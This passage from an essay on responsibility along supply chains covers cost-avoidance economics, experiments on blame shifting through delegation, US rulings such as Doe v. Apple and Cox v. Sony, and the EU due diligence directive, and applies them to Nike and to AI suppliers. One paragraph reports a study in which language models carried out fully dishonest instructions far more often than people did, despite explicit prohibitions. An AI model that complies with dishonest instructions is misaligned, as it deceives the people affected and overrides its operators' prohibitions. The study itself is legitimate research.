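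It may be wrong to take part in a harm even when refusing would change nothing. Most people would not excuse a hired killer just because another was available. If a rival would make the sale anyway, refusing is less likely to prevent harm, but that does not make the seller's profit legitimate.

### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

Economists often set blame aside and ask who could have prevented the harm at the least cost. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi popularized the term "cheapest cost avoider" for this party. In theory, making that party pay for harm leads it to take the precautions that are worth taking, which minimizes society's combined cost of accidents and prevention.

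Suppose a supplier sells an AI model to a deployer, and the expected harm is 10. The supplier can halve the harm at a cost of 2, and the deployer can halve it at a cost of 4. If both act, the second precaution halves the remaining harm.

| Who acts | Harm left | Cost of precautions | Total | Gain over doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Supplier only | 5 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
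| Deployer only | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| Both | 2.5 | 6 | 8.5 | 1.5 |

The supplier should act alone, because once it has acted, the deployer would spend 4 to prevent only a further 2.5 in expected harm. This counts against the idea that everyone in a chain should take every precaution. But the answer depends on the size of the harm. With an expected harm of 20, the net gain would be 8 if the supplier acted alone and 9 if both acted, so both should act.

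The number of deployers can matter even more. If 100 deployers each face an expected harm of 10, a single fix by the supplier that still costs 2 would gain 498, against 100 if every deployer acted separately. A fix that works for everyone would probably cost more, so suppose it costs 50. With one deployer, it would prevent only 5 in harm, less than it costs. With 12 deployers it gains 10, slightly less than the 12 they would gain by acting themselves. With 13 or more, the supplier's fix gains more than separate action, and with 100 it gains 450.

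But a general fix can also spoil harmless uses. If only ten of the 100 deployers have a risky use, and the fix makes the product worse for the other 90 by half a unit each, the supplier's fix prevents 50 of harm, costs 2 and destroys 45 of value, for a gain of 3. If the ten risky deployers took their own precautions, they would gain 10. So a supplier with many customers is best placed to fix faults that they all share, while the customers are better placed to deal with dangers specific to their own use. Similarly, a lead firm such as Nike could do more than each factory manager working alone if it could approve one safer cleaning solvent for every shoe factory.

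In theory, the law need not identify the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply. A deployer that had to pay for all the harm would offer the supplier between 2 and 4 to take the precaution, and both would be better off. Reed and colleagues doubt that AI companies will make such contracts, because suppliers keep information confidential, deployers may not know what to ask for, and suppliers will hesitate to promise how an unpredictable system will behave.

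The paper proposes that regulators allocate responsibility by each company's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent the harm, while the business that uses the AI remains primarily responsible. Microsoft, which sells AI to such businesses, funded the research. The proposal partly goes against Microsoft's interest because it would make suppliers subject to the rules, but it still places the main responsibility on their customers.

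Splitting the bill for harm between supplier and deployer can leave neither with a financial reason to prevent it, as the table's figures show. Suppose the law makes the supplier pay 30% of any harm and the deployer 70%. The supplier's precaution would save it 1.5 and cost 2, while the deployer's would save it 3.5 and cost 4. Neither acts, although the supplier's precaution would save 5 in total. The same is true whenever the supplier's share is between 20% and 40%. It is therefore safer to give each party specific duties, such as testing for particular faults, than to divide the bill.

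The test also depends on how harm is valued. If an economist values a death by lost earnings, the death of a low-paid Vietnamese shoe worker will look like a small loss, and most precautions will look too expensive. The test is better at assigning future duties than at judging the past, because being able to prevent harm most cheaply does not make a company guilty of it.

### Four questions for buyers and sellers

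Four questions bring these arguments together, and they can be put to a company looking either up or down its supply chain.

| | A buyer and its contractor | A seller and its customer |
|---|---|---|
| **Knowledge** | Did it know how the workers lived and worked, or could it have found out? | Did it know about the harmful use, or could it have found out? |
| **Control** | Could it change the contractor's conduct, alone or with other buyers? | Could it limit, monitor or withdraw the product, alone or with other sellers? |
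| **Benefit** | Did it gain from the harm, for example through a lower price? | Did it gain from the harmful use, and by how much? |
| **Refusal** | Would leaving help the workers, or cost them their jobs? | Would refusing to sell prevent the harm, or would a rival step in? |

Blame depends mostly on what a company knew and controlled, and a company can influence both. One that splits its orders among hundreds of factories has less control over each, and one that collects no records learns little. It would be odd to excuse either for this, so blame should also depend on what the company could have known and done at a reasonable cost. Benefiting from a wrong is weaker evidence of guilt, since a company may have had no way to notice the wrong. It is a better reason for the company to share the cost of a remedy, especially where low prices depended on underpaid work.

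Cutting off a supplier and cutting off a customer harm different people. When Nike stopped buying from Saga, stitchers its rules were meant to protect suffered most. When a seller refuses a customer who intends harm, the intended victims lose nothing, though the customer's innocent employees and users may. Zwolinski's warning against taking away a poor person's best option is therefore a serious reason for a buyer to stay with a bad factory and improve it, but it gives a seller no similar reason to keep supplying an abusive customer.

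## Experiments on whether delegating a harm shifts the blame

"Our contractor did it" works as a public defence only if the public accepts it. Economists have tested this with games in which people divide small sums of money, either themselves or through somebody else. Psychologists and management researchers have described a company's conduct to people and asked them to judge it. In most of the games, blame moves to the go-between, but in studies of brands, much of it stays with the brand.

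### Dividing money through somebody else

In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) put students in Zurich into anonymous groups of four: a decider, a possible delegate and two receivers. Each group had 20 points, worth three Swiss francs apiece. A fair split gave everyone 5 points, and an unfair one gave the decider and the delegate 9 each and the receivers 1 each. The decider could pick a split or pass the choice to the delegate, who could not refuse it. One receiver, picked at random, could then spend a point to take up to seven points from the others, and the researchers treated these losses as a measure of blame.

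The main version had 144 players, and two variants changed the decider's options. In one, the decider could delegate only to a die roll, which gave the unfair split 40% of the time. In the other, the decider could be unfair only by delegating.

| How the unfair split came about | Average points the decider lost | Average points the delegate lost |
|---|---|---|
| Decider chose it | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| Delegate chose it | 1.31 | 3.96 |
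| Die chose it | 2.98 | 0.68 |
| Delegate chose it, and the decider could not have | 1.53 | 2.85 |

Passing the choice to another person reduced the decider's punishment by about 70%. Passing it to a die reduced it much less. Deciders seemed to expect this, since 56% of them delegated when receivers could punish and only 17% did when receivers could not. Delegating also earned deciders the most, an average of 5.93 points, against 4.80 for a fair split and 4.73 for an openly unfair one. When another 96 people played ten rounds, receivers did not become harsher with experience towards deciders who delegated.

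Bartling and Fischbacher proposed a formula for responsibility that predicted punishment better than the outcome or the players' intentions did. Let *p* be an observer's estimate, before the decider moves, of the chance of an unfair split, and let *q* be the estimate afterwards. If the split is unfair, the decider's share of responsibility is (*q* − *p*) / (1 − *p*) and the delegate bears the rest. In the last variant in the table, outsiders guessed that 62% of deciders would delegate and that 39% of delegates would then choose the unfair split. So *p* is 0.62 × 0.39, or about 0.24, *q* is 0.39, and the decider's share is about 0.2.

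Some buyers would still bear responsibility under the formula. If people expect 30% of factories to abuse their workers, and a brand orders from one where the chance is 90%, the brand's share is 0.6 / 0.7, or about 86%. A brand whose factory looked no worse than average would bear none.

Real punishers are more forgiving of deciders than the formula implies. Grossman and Oexl ran a game in which delegating ruled out a fair result, so by the formula the decider should carry all the blame. Deciders who delegated still lost less to punishment than those who were openly selfish, and the intermediary lost more.

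Coffman (2011), in *Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)*, found that people were punished less when they acted through an intermediary, even one who did nothing. In a game with 64 participants, player A could split $10 with C or first sell B the right to split it. B had no say in the sale. A fourth player, D, could then cut A's earnings. On average, D took $5.22 from players who kept the whole $10 and $4.30 from those who sold the right for $10. C got nothing in either case, since B had no money left to share after a $10 sale.

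That drop of 18% is far smaller than the one in Zurich, perhaps because B had made no choice that anyone could resent and D could punish only A. It was also uneven, as 28 of the 64 players never punished the direct route more harshly. In another version, where the go-between took money from the receiver, the difference could have been due to chance. Confusion does not seem to explain the leniency, since it also appeared among the 46 players who expected a sale to make the split less equal.

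Punishers paid more attention to what A gained than to what C lost. They deducted $1.27 from a player who sold the right for $5 to someone who kept everything, and $0.69 from a player who split the money evenly. Both players had made $5, but in the first case C got nothing from the game. IGC's *Lucas Coffman*, a profile of the economist by a research centre on growth, extends the finding to Apple and says people blame the company less because others make its iPods. That is a conjecture, because the game had no brand, newspapers or workers.

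Delegation can also change how much harm people do. Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010), in *Self-Interest through Delegation*, ran three experiments in which principals repeatedly either decided how much to share with a recipient or hired agents to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, often close to nothing. Principals could get this result without asking for it, by continuing to hire agents who shared little. Similarly, a brand that gives each order to the cheapest factory can cause low wages without asking for them.

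### Companies that sell the problem on

*Dirty Work, Clean Hands* (Paharia, Kassam and colleagues, 2009) begins with a real case. In 2005 the drug company Merck sold the rights to two cancer drugs to a smaller firm, Ovation, but went on making them. Ovation raised the price, and some patients' monthly bills went from $160 to $1,100.

In the first experiment, 150 people read about an invented company with a cancer drug that sold at $3 a pill. Some read that the company raised the price to $9, and others that it sold the rights to a smaller company, which raised the price to $15. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 was very unethical, the original company scored 6.85 when it raised the price itself and 5.05 when it sold the rights, although patients paid more after the sale. A third group saw both versions side by side and thought the sale was worse.

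The same reversal appeared in the stories about a developer that sold polluted land to a firm that cleaned up none of it, and a power company that sold a coal plant to a firm that turned down the pollution controls. All three stories are closer to the customer defence than to Nike's case, because in each the company sold something and the buyer did the harm. They suggest that people who hear about only one company's sale will judge the seller fairly leniently.

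A larger experiment kept the final price at $9 and varied what the company knew and controlled. People in Kentucky each judged one of four versions, and a smaller group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, judged all four side by side.

| What the company did | Judged alone (518 people) | Judged side by side (43 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Raised the price itself | 7.45 | 5.92 |
| Sold the rights to a firm that raised it | 5.85 | 4.56 |
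| Did so knowing that the firm would raise it | 6.35 | 5.77 |
| Hired the firm to sell the drug at the higher price | 6.62 | 5.76 |

The last row is most like a lead firm and its contractor, since the company set the price by contract and kept the gain. People who judged this case alone were still 0.83 points more lenient towards the company than towards one that acted directly, about half the leniency they showed towards a plain sale. For people who could compare the cases, the contract made almost no difference.

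Suspicion also made people less lenient. In a further experiment with 142 people, those who first read that the company might have sold the drug to avoid bad press judged it more harshly (5.42) than those who read this only after giving their rating (4.40). A company that raised the price itself scored 6.36. Nike's critics encouraged the same kind of suspicion, for instance with Ballinger's annotated pay stub. Nobody has tested whether this is why the contractor defence failed, but it would help to explain why a defence that works on people who hear one version of a story worked badly after years of press coverage.

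### Brands and their suppliers

Studies usually find that people blame a brand for harm its suppliers cause. *Chain liability in multitier supply chains* (Hartmann and Benoit, 2014) reported four experiments in which consumers read about a supplier that had damaged the environment. Consumers held the brand more responsible when the damage was severe, when the supplier rather than an outside event had caused it, and when a company rather than a single employee had made the decision. Their judgments did not depend on how many firms stood between the brand and the supplier, how big the brand was or whether it had an environmental management system. Consumers who blamed the brand more were also angrier and more inclined to boycott it.

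Vandenbergh, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *The Moral Boundary of the Firm*, partly disagree with the earlier finding on distance. In three surveys with 2,400 respondents, they described an invented maker of outdoor furniture whose suppliers polluted the air, and made clear that the company had not agreed to bear its suppliers' liabilities. Respondents blamed the company for its direct suppliers' pollution and, less so, for that of its suppliers' suppliers. The earlier finding of no difference does not rule out a small one, and the newer surveys were designed to examine this boundary, so they deserve somewhat more weight on this point.

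If so, a company can lower its share of the blame by putting a respectable supplier between itself and a dirty one. Respondents also blamed a buyer more when it had more control over the supplier, so a company that tries to control its suppliers and fails may look worse than one that never tried. Vandenbergh and colleagues point out both incentives. But trying to control suppliers can also help a company. In an earlier study by Amengual, Mota and Rustler, which Vandenbergh and colleagues summarise, people judged multinationals by stricter standards than the legal ones, and cared most about the company's relationship with the supplier and whether it had tried to check for abuses.

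Vandenbergh and colleagues found in their survey that blame had only limited effects on what people intended to buy. They name Nike in their introduction among firms that suffered severe economic consequences over their suppliers, but Nike's sales kept growing through the first big wave of criticism, which fits the survey result better.

In *Sweatshop labor is wrong unless the shoes are cute*, Paharia, Vohs and Deshpandé (2013) asked people about a Caribbean holiday at a resort with questionable labour practices. People were more willing to endorse sweatshop labour when the holiday was for themselves than for their friends. They also agreed more with economic justifications for sweatshops, such as that any job is better than none, when they liked the shoes. A customer who accepts the economic argument may therefore be excusing a purchase rather than judging a company. This doesn't make the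 argument wrong, and Zwolinski's version of it does not depend on who is shopping.

A company that drops the contractor defence may not get all its customers back. Hartmann, Forkmann and Benoit tested what a brand can do after a supplier's misconduct. Consumers thought ending the contract, monitoring the supplier and helping it to improve were about equally good responses. Combining them won back more customers, but intention to buy stayed below its level before the incident. The three responses affect workers very differently, as Saga's stitchers found when Nike left. Customers' approval therefore gives a brand little reason to choose the slower remedy that keeps people in work.

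### Why the findings differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study compared. Bartling and Fischbacher compared a person who acts directly with one who delegates. Hartmann and Benoit compared a near supplier with a distant one, so someone else did the harm in all their stories. Blame could fall a good deal when a company first hands over the work, then barely change as the chain grows longer. The 2009 ratings also fit this, because a company that sold its drug to a firm that raised the price still received substantial blame, scoring 5.85 out of 10.

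The go-between also differs. In the Zurich game, the delegate was the decider's equal, chose freely and earned as much as the decider from the unfair split, so a receiver had good reason to be angry with the delegate. A village middleman in Sialkot earned far less than Nike. Few readers of Life could have named one, and people can only shift blame to someone they know about. Nike's logo was on the ball, and Nike was the only firm in the chain that an American shopper could avoid.

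The small stakes limit what the games can show about large companies, though it isn't obvious in which direction they skew the results. Receivers in Zurich gave up about three francs of real money to punish, which makes their choices more convincing than ratings on a ten-point scale. But they knew exactly who had done what, and the players were students who had harmed nobody outside the room. People argue about the facts of a real supply chain for years, and the company usually has most of the information.

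Short written cases have the opposite weakness. They can be about cancer drugs and pollution, but participants give up nothing by being angry with an invented firm. In 2009, Paharia and colleagues asked 743 people whether they would hire an underpaid cleaner, paying either the cleaner or an agency. The average answers for the two arrangements differed by about half a point on a ten-point scale, which could just about be chance. The studies are good evidence that people judge indirect harm more gently when they see it on its own, but poor evidence for how many customers a company would lose.

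### Delegating to a machine

Köbis and colleagues (2025, Nature) tested whether people cheat more when a machine does it for them. Participants earned more for reporting higher die rolls, so they could gain by lying. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they gave a machine a general goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit, only 12 to 16% asked for full honesty. They cheated less when they had to write explicit rules for the machine, which would have meant spelling out the lie. People are more comfortable getting a dishonest result when they do not have to ask for it, which is the pattern Hamman and colleagues found with human agents.

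When Köbis and colleagues gave fully dishonest instructions to people and to language models, the people sometimes refused, and the models were far more likely to comply. Explicit prohibitions made the models comply less often but usually did not stop them. The models dated from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may refuse more often. A foreman in a supply chain can refuse to hire a child, and handing a task to a model that obeys removes a person who might object.

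These experiments measured what people do, not whom others blame. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad and colleagues (2020) asked people about hypothetical accidents in which a car controlled jointly by a human and a machine killed a pedestrian. When only one had made an error, people blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both had made errors, people blamed the machine less than the human.

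This helps a company that wants to blame its customers, since the driver is the user and the machine is the manufacturer's product. But a driver is at the wheel and can be expected to brake. Many AI products also have a deployer between the developer and the user. If people assign blame for these products as they do for footballs, they will look first to the company whose name is on the service, which may be neither the developer nor the cloud provider.

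## Court rulings and statutes on buyers and sellers

Shoppers who blame Nike for conditions in a supplier's factory can buy another brand, but a worker who wants compensation from Nike has to show a court that the company broke a legal duty. American courts have seldom found such a duty, so the argument that contractors are responsible has succeeded much more often in court than it did in the newspapers. Sellers who argue that their customers are responsible have also done well in court.

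Judges decided most of these cases before trial. When a company asks for a dismissal, the judge assumes that the plaintiffs' account is true and decides whether the law would then give them anything. The rulings therefore prove little about what happened on a farm or in a mine. They show what the law will enforce, not what is right, because a judge who thinks a company behaved badly still has to find a rule that it broke.

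### What a code of conduct promises workers

In 2005 employees of Wal-Mart's suppliers in China, Bangladesh, Indonesia, Swaziland and Nicaragua sued the retailer in California. Wal-Mart had written a code of conduct in 1992, the same year as Nike, and put it into its supply contracts. Wal-Mart could cancel its orders with any supplier that broke the code or refused an inspection.

The workers said Wal-Mart knew its suppliers often broke the code. By their account, only 8% of its audits in 2004 were unannounced, workers were coached on how to answer auditors, and inspectors were pressured to write good reports about bad factories. The workers also said Wal-Mart's low prices and short deadlines forced suppliers to break the rules.

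In *Doe v. Wal-Mart* (Gould, 2009), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected all of the workers' claims. Their main argument was that Wal-Mart had made a contractual promise, for their benefit, to monitor its suppliers. They cited the code's statement that Wal-Mart "will undertake affirmative measures, such as on-site inspection", to monitor them. Gould replied that the sentence appeared under the heading "Right of inspection". The contract also set penalties for suppliers that broke the code but none for Wal-Mart if it failed to inspect. Gould concluded that Wal-Mart had reserved a right to inspect without taking on a duty.

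The court's reading of "will undertake" is the most debatable part of the ruling, because the phrase sounds like a promise. But even on the workers' reading, it is hard to see what Wal-Mart's suppliers would have gained by making it promise to inspect them. The suppliers had promised to follow the code, but Gould held that workers could not enforce that promise against Wal-Mart, because a third party can enforce a promise only against whoever made it. At best, the code might help workers sue their own employers, which a buyer using the contractor defence would say are the right companies to sue.

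The other arguments failed for related reasons:

- Wal-Mart was not a joint employer, because that takes day-to-day authority over employment decisions. Setting prices, deadlines and quality is normal for a buyer.
- It was not negligent, because it had never undertaken to protect the workers. Any inspections it made were voluntary and created no duty.
- It did not have to hand over profits from the workers' mistreatment, because its connection with them was too remote.

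Nike was closer to its shoe factories than Wal-Mart was to its suppliers, since it stationed its own staff there. It would probably still have won on joint employment. Gould contrasted Wal-Mart with a company that owned the workshop and its equipment and took a large part in hiring and firing, and Nike's staff mostly monitored quality and production.

Under the ruling, a company can write a code of conduct and send inspectors without becoming liable to the workers. This removes one excuse for not inspecting, but the company also faces little legal risk if its inspections are careless. Its public statements about them can carry more risk, as Nike found when Marc Kasky sued it for false advertising.

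### Child labour on cocoa farms

The plaintiffs in *Nestlé v. Doe* were six people from Mali who said that traffickers had taken them to Ivory Coast as children and enslaved them on cocoa farms. They sued Nestlé's American company and Cargill, a commodity trader. Neither company owned the farms, but both bought cocoa from them and gave them training, tools, fertiliser and cash in return for the exclusive right to buy their crops. The plaintiffs argued that this gave the companies enough leverage to stop the abuse. The companies' position resembles Nike's in Southeast Asia, where Nike guaranteed orders and advised on new factories.

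The Supreme Court did not reach the question of leverage. The plaintiffs had sued under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners bring certain claims under international law in American federal courts. The Court had already ruled out such claims over conduct abroad. In 2021 it held that "general corporate activity" in the United States, such as decisions made at headquarters, did not turn the events in Ivory Coast into an American case. The ruling was based on where the conduct took place and did not decide whether Nestlé had any responsibility for the farms.

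Nobody can use the Alien Tort Statute this way any longer. In *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court held that courts may not create new claims under it, which leaves only a few historical ones, such as piracy. Workers in a foreign supply chain therefore depend mainly on a newer trafficking law.

### Children mining cobalt in Congo

The Trafficking Victims Protection Reauthorization Act of 2008 lets victims of forced labour sue anyone who knowingly benefits from taking part in a "venture" that the person knew, or should have known, used forced labour. In 2019 injured cobalt miners and their families sued Apple, Alphabet, Microsoft, Dell and Tesla under the act. Almost two-thirds of the world's cobalt, which is used in rechargeable batteries, comes from the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where some people dig it by hand in open pits and crude tunnels.

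The suit concerned 16 miners who had started as children, five of whom had died. One of the others left school at nine and at fifteen was carrying bags of rock for ten to fifteen cents a trip when he fell into a tunnel and was paralysed. According to the complaint, all 16 were injured at mines run by subsidiaries of Glencore, Huayou or Eurasian Resources, which sold cobalt to the technology companies directly or through a refiner. The plaintiffs alleged that everyone in the chain knew about the forced labour and deliberately kept the chain opaque.

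The companies answered that they were merely "end-purchasers of a fungible metal", separated from the mines by many independent firms. In *John Doe 1 v. Apple Inc* (Rao, 2024), the D.C. Circuit, another federal appeals court, held that the miners still had the right to bring their claim for damages, because Congress had chosen to make indirect participants liable, much as courts had long done with people who aid a wrong.

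The miners lost on the meaning of "participation in a venture". Rao held that it requires more than an ordinary purchase. The technology companies owned no part of their suppliers and did not share the suppliers' profits or risks, so buying cobalt did not make them partners in how others mined it. The miners pointed to an outside audit of Huayou that Apple had arranged, an industry alliance that suppliers had to join, and a model mining project, but Rao found that these efforts did not give the companies control either.

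Finally, the miners argued that the technology companies had market power because they and the rest of the venture controlled 80 to 85% of the Congolese cobalt supply chain. But that figure included the suppliers, and the miners' complaint did not estimate how much of any supplier's cobalt the five companies bought. Without that estimate, the miners' request for an order to stop the abuse also failed, because the suppliers might have sold to someone else.

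This part of the ruling is reasonable on the facts before the court, but it puts plaintiffs in a difficult position. The companies and their suppliers hold the purchase figures, and plaintiffs usually get access to them only after their complaint survives a motion to dismiss. Nike's critics had better figures, since they knew that it took 70% of Saga's work and was the only customer of three Indonesian contractors. A suit with figures like these would not fail for vagueness, but it might still fail because Rao assumed only for the sake of argument that market power could ever be enough.

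Rao also left open whether the miners' work was forced labour in the legal sense. The lower court thought they had not shown that it was. Hunger had driven most of them to the mines, though some described debts to sponsors and threats of blacklisting. An AI company that invests in its data-labelling vendor cannot argue, as Apple could, that it owns no part of its supplier. But the statute covers only forced labour and trafficking, so low pay alone does not violate it.

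In a later case, eight Malians sued seven cocoa importers, including Nestlé, Hershey and Mars, under the same trafficking law, according to FindLaw. The D.C. Circuit (2025) upheld the dismissal because the plaintiffs had not plausibly connected the importers with the farms where they had worked. The miners, by contrast, could name the mines and the companies that bought from them. So a buyer is harder to sue when its supply chain is harder to trace, regardless of the working conditions.

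### Selling to people who misuse the product

Secondary liability is legal responsibility for helping or enabling someone else's wrong. Between 2023 and 2026, the Supreme Court decided three secondary liability cases involving companies that had supplied an ordinary product or service to the public while knowing that some people misused it. The companies won all three, and no justice dissented.

*Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) arose from a terrorist attack that killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub. A victim's family sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for hosting posts that the Islamic State used to recruit and raise money, and for recommending them through their algorithms. The Court found that the complaint did not show the companies had "consciously and culpably" taken part in the attack so as to help it succeed, because they had treated the Islamic State like any other user and the link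 between their services and this attack was thin.

In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the Mexican government's lawsuit against seven American gun makers over weapons that reached drug cartels (The Volokh Conspiracy, *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson*, 2025). The makers sold to distributors, who sold to dealers, some of whom supplied the cartels. The justices had little doubt that the makers knew such sales happened, but Mexico had not identified the dealers or shown that the makers favoured them. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that a manufacturer is not the accomplice of "every unaffiliated retailer whom it fails to make follow the law".

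*Justices reject Mexico's suit against gun manufacturers* (Howe, 2025) reports that Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, in a separate opinion, thought Mexico was faulting the whole industry for "practices that legislatures and voters have declined to prohibit". She seems to suggest that they should act, rather than the courts. That reasoning is sound for a court, but it offers nothing to Mexicans, who do not vote in American elections.

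The third case is the most useful for cloud and model providers because the seller had a continuing relationship with its customers and received complaints about them. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), music companies sued an internet provider with about six million subscribers. Over two years they had sent Cox 163,148 notices identifying connections used to copy music illegally. Cox sent warnings, suspended accounts and could cut a subscriber off after 13 notices. In that period it cut off 32 subscribers for copying and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had stopped 98% of the copying that the notices identified.

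This case did go to trial, and a jury awarded the music companies $1 billion, or about $100,000 for each work copied. An appeals court threw out the sum but agreed that Cox was liable for serving customers it knew were copying. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for seven justices that a provider is liable only if it intends its service to be used for infringement, and that knowing about infringement and doing too little to stop it does not prove intent.

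### What would count as helping

All three rulings turn on intent. A seller has to mean to help the wrong succeed, and general knowledge that some customers will misuse an ordinary product is not enough to show that. Plaintiffs have four main ways to show it:

1. The seller encourages the misuse. In an earlier case, two file-sharing companies marketed their software as a tool for copying music and films illegally.
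2. The product has no significant lawful use. Sony's Betamax video recorder passed this test in 1984, because people could record a programme to watch later.
3. The seller gives wrongdoers special treatment, for example by adapting the product to their purpose.
4. The seller supplies a particular person, knowing that this person is practically certain to commit a particular wrong.

The fourth comes from Justice Sonia Sotomayor's separate opinion in *Cox*, which Jackson joined. Her example is someone who hands over a gun knowing for certain that the recipient will shoot somebody with it. The law can treat the giver as intending a death even if the giver doesn't want anyone to die. A plaintiff who cannot point to a particular crime would have to show help so pervasive and systematic that it amounts to taking part.

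The majority in *Cox* left copyright owners only the first two routes. Sotomayor objected that an internet provider could now, without liability, serve a customer who says a rival cut him off for years of piracy. She still thought Cox should win, because the notices identified only a connection, so Cox could not tell whether the copier was a parent, a lodger or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password.

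That reasoning protects some AI companies better than others. A chip maker that sells through distributors is in much the same position as the gun makers. A cloud provider with a named business customer knows more than Cox did, and a model developer whose staff read a flagged conversation may know both who the user is and what the user is planning. Under Sotomayor's approach, supplying that user anyway could count as helping. In copyright cases, the majority's narrower rule applies. *The Supreme Court Reins In ISP Copyright Liability*, a note from the law firm Knobbe Martens, describes possible implications for generative AI services. The rule would not protect a developer accused of copying works itself.

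A test that requires specific knowledge gives sellers a reason to avoid learning too much. Sotomayor made a similar complaint about the majority's rule, which let Cox drop its warnings without legal risk. The trafficking law reduces this problem by also covering people who should have known about the abuse.

Two trafficking cases that Rao discussed show sellers going too far. In one, the operators of a motel kept renting a room to a man after it was obvious that he was abusing a young woman there, and demanded more money. In the other, the business software company Salesforce gave advice and tailored support to Backpage, a website that ran prostitution advertisements, and helped it grow. An appeals court let that suit continue in 2023. Salesforce is the closest of these companies to a modern cloud provider, and its close, continuing relationship with one customer hurt its case.

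### When a seller builds the tool to order

The plaintiffs in *Cisco* made stronger allegations of intent than the plaintiffs in any of these cases. They practised Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that the Chinese government banned in 1999, and said that officials had used Cisco's technology to find, arrest and torture believers. They alleged that Cisco competed for the contract because China's engineers could not build the surveillance system that the Communist Party wanted. They also alleged that Cisco promised in its marketing to support the campaign against Falun Gong and described believers as "viruses" in internal files. According to their complaint, its engineers in California then designed tools to identify individual believers from their internet activity, and kept upgrading them.

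If this is true, Cisco promoted the harmful use, tailored its product to it and knew who the customer was. The Court did not dispute that such conduct could amount to helping. Six justices held that the plaintiffs had no claim, because the Alien Tort Statute gives courts power to hear cases and only Congress can create new grounds for suing. Eight of the nine agreed that a separate law against torture covers those who subject someone to it, but not those who help them.

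The majority acknowledged that such cases often involve "heinous and inhumane acts" and suggested that the political branches or international bodies might provide redress. So a company could meet every part of the test for helping and still owe its victims nothing in an American federal court, because no law lets them sue. *The Supreme Court's Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, criticises the decision on this ground. The title slightly overstates the ruling's effect, since export controls can still stop a sale, but those controls do nothing for people whom the technology has already harmed.

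### A presumption against the importer

Legislators can avoid arguments about intent and participation by imposing duties on companies in advance. The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, which Congress passed in December 2021, does this for goods connected with Xinjiang, where Chinese authorities have detained Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities and put many of them to work. US customs has enforced the Act's main rule since June 2022.

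Under the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, US customs officials presume that forced labour went into any goods made wholly or partly in Xinjiang, or by a company on a government list, and keep those goods out. An importer can win an exception only by following the official guidance on checking its suppliers, answering all the government's questions and providing "clear and convincing" evidence that nobody was forced to work. An importer can also show that the law does not apply by tracing its materials and proving that none came from Xinjiang or a listed company.

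The miners in the cobalt case lost partly because they could not say how much cobalt each company bought through a complicated supply chain. Under the forced-labour act, by contrast, the importer bears the consequences when a chain is too complicated to trace, even if it honestly does not know where its goods came from. The act's enforcement priorities include polysilicon, the refined silicon used in solar panels and chips, so the rule could reach the AI industry.

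Zwolinski's warning about taking away jobs that workers have chosen matters little here, because the law targets work that people did not choose. But the law does not compensate anyone, and a manufacturer can sell the rejected goods in another country. It would not have helped the Congolese miners or the children in Sialkot. Customs officers can stop a container, but they have no authority over labelled data that arrives over the internet.

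Johnston found this last weakness in many other countries' laws too. He analysed more than a dozen enacted and proposed laws that require companies to check their supply chains for abuses, and concluded that only some apply to AI companies, partly because many were written for physical goods. He also found that AI companies were not meeting their existing obligations. The United States has no general law requiring such checks. Johnston still thinks existing trade, labour and environmental law gives governments more ways to act upstream than downstream.

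### The European due diligence directive

The European Union's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, adopted in 2024, is broader. It requires large companies to carry out due diligence, a continuing process of finding, preventing and remedying human rights and environmental harm in their own operations, their subsidiaries and their chain of business partners. They must set up a complaints procedure, monitor whether their measures work and help repair harm that they cause or jointly cause.

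The EU postponed the directive in 2025 and narrowed it considerably in 2026.

| | As adopted in 2024 | As amended by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU companies covered | More than 1,000 employees and €450 million in worldwide turnover | More than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in worldwide turnover |
| Non-EU companies covered | More than €450 million in turnover within the EU | More than €1.5 billion in turnover within the EU |
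| When companies must comply | In stages from July 2027 | From July 2029 |
| Victims' right to sue | A common EU rule on liability | Left to each country's law |

Member states have until July 2028 to write the directive into national law, and fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. The directive covers Nike and the largest cloud companies because they sell enough in Europe. Most labelling vendors and smaller model developers fall below its thresholds, though a large customer might still have to check them.

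The directive covers both goods and services upstream in the supply chain, so a big AI company would have to consider the people who label its data as well as those who mine the metals in its hardware. This closes the gap that Johnston describes, at least for the biggest firms. The loss of the common liability rule matters more to the workers, who would again depend on national courts to decide whether a European buyer owes them anything.

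The law's downstream duties are much narrower. They cover partners that distribute, transport or store a company's product on its behalf, but not what the customer does with the product. A chip maker would have to consider how a haulier treats its drivers, but not whether the laboratory receiving the chips uses them for surveillance. It would not have to consider even the haulier if the chips are subject to export controls and the government has approved the export. The law sets no downstream duties for services, so it does not require a company that rents out computing or sells access to a model to check its customers.

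The directive is narrower here than the United Nations Guiding Principles, which cover clients as well as suppliers, though no court enforces them. The EU regulates some harmful uses of AI separately through its AI Act, and it relies mainly on export controls for chips.

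## Interviews and testimony from AI data workers and developers

In the AI industry, data labellers and content moderators are the workers most like Nike's contract workers. Labellers tag or rate text, pictures or video so that a model can learn from them, for instance by marking which passages contain threats. Moderators review posts that social network users have reported and decide which to remove. Both jobs can mean looking at abuse all day, and in the best-known Kenyan cases the same outsourcing firm hired people for both.

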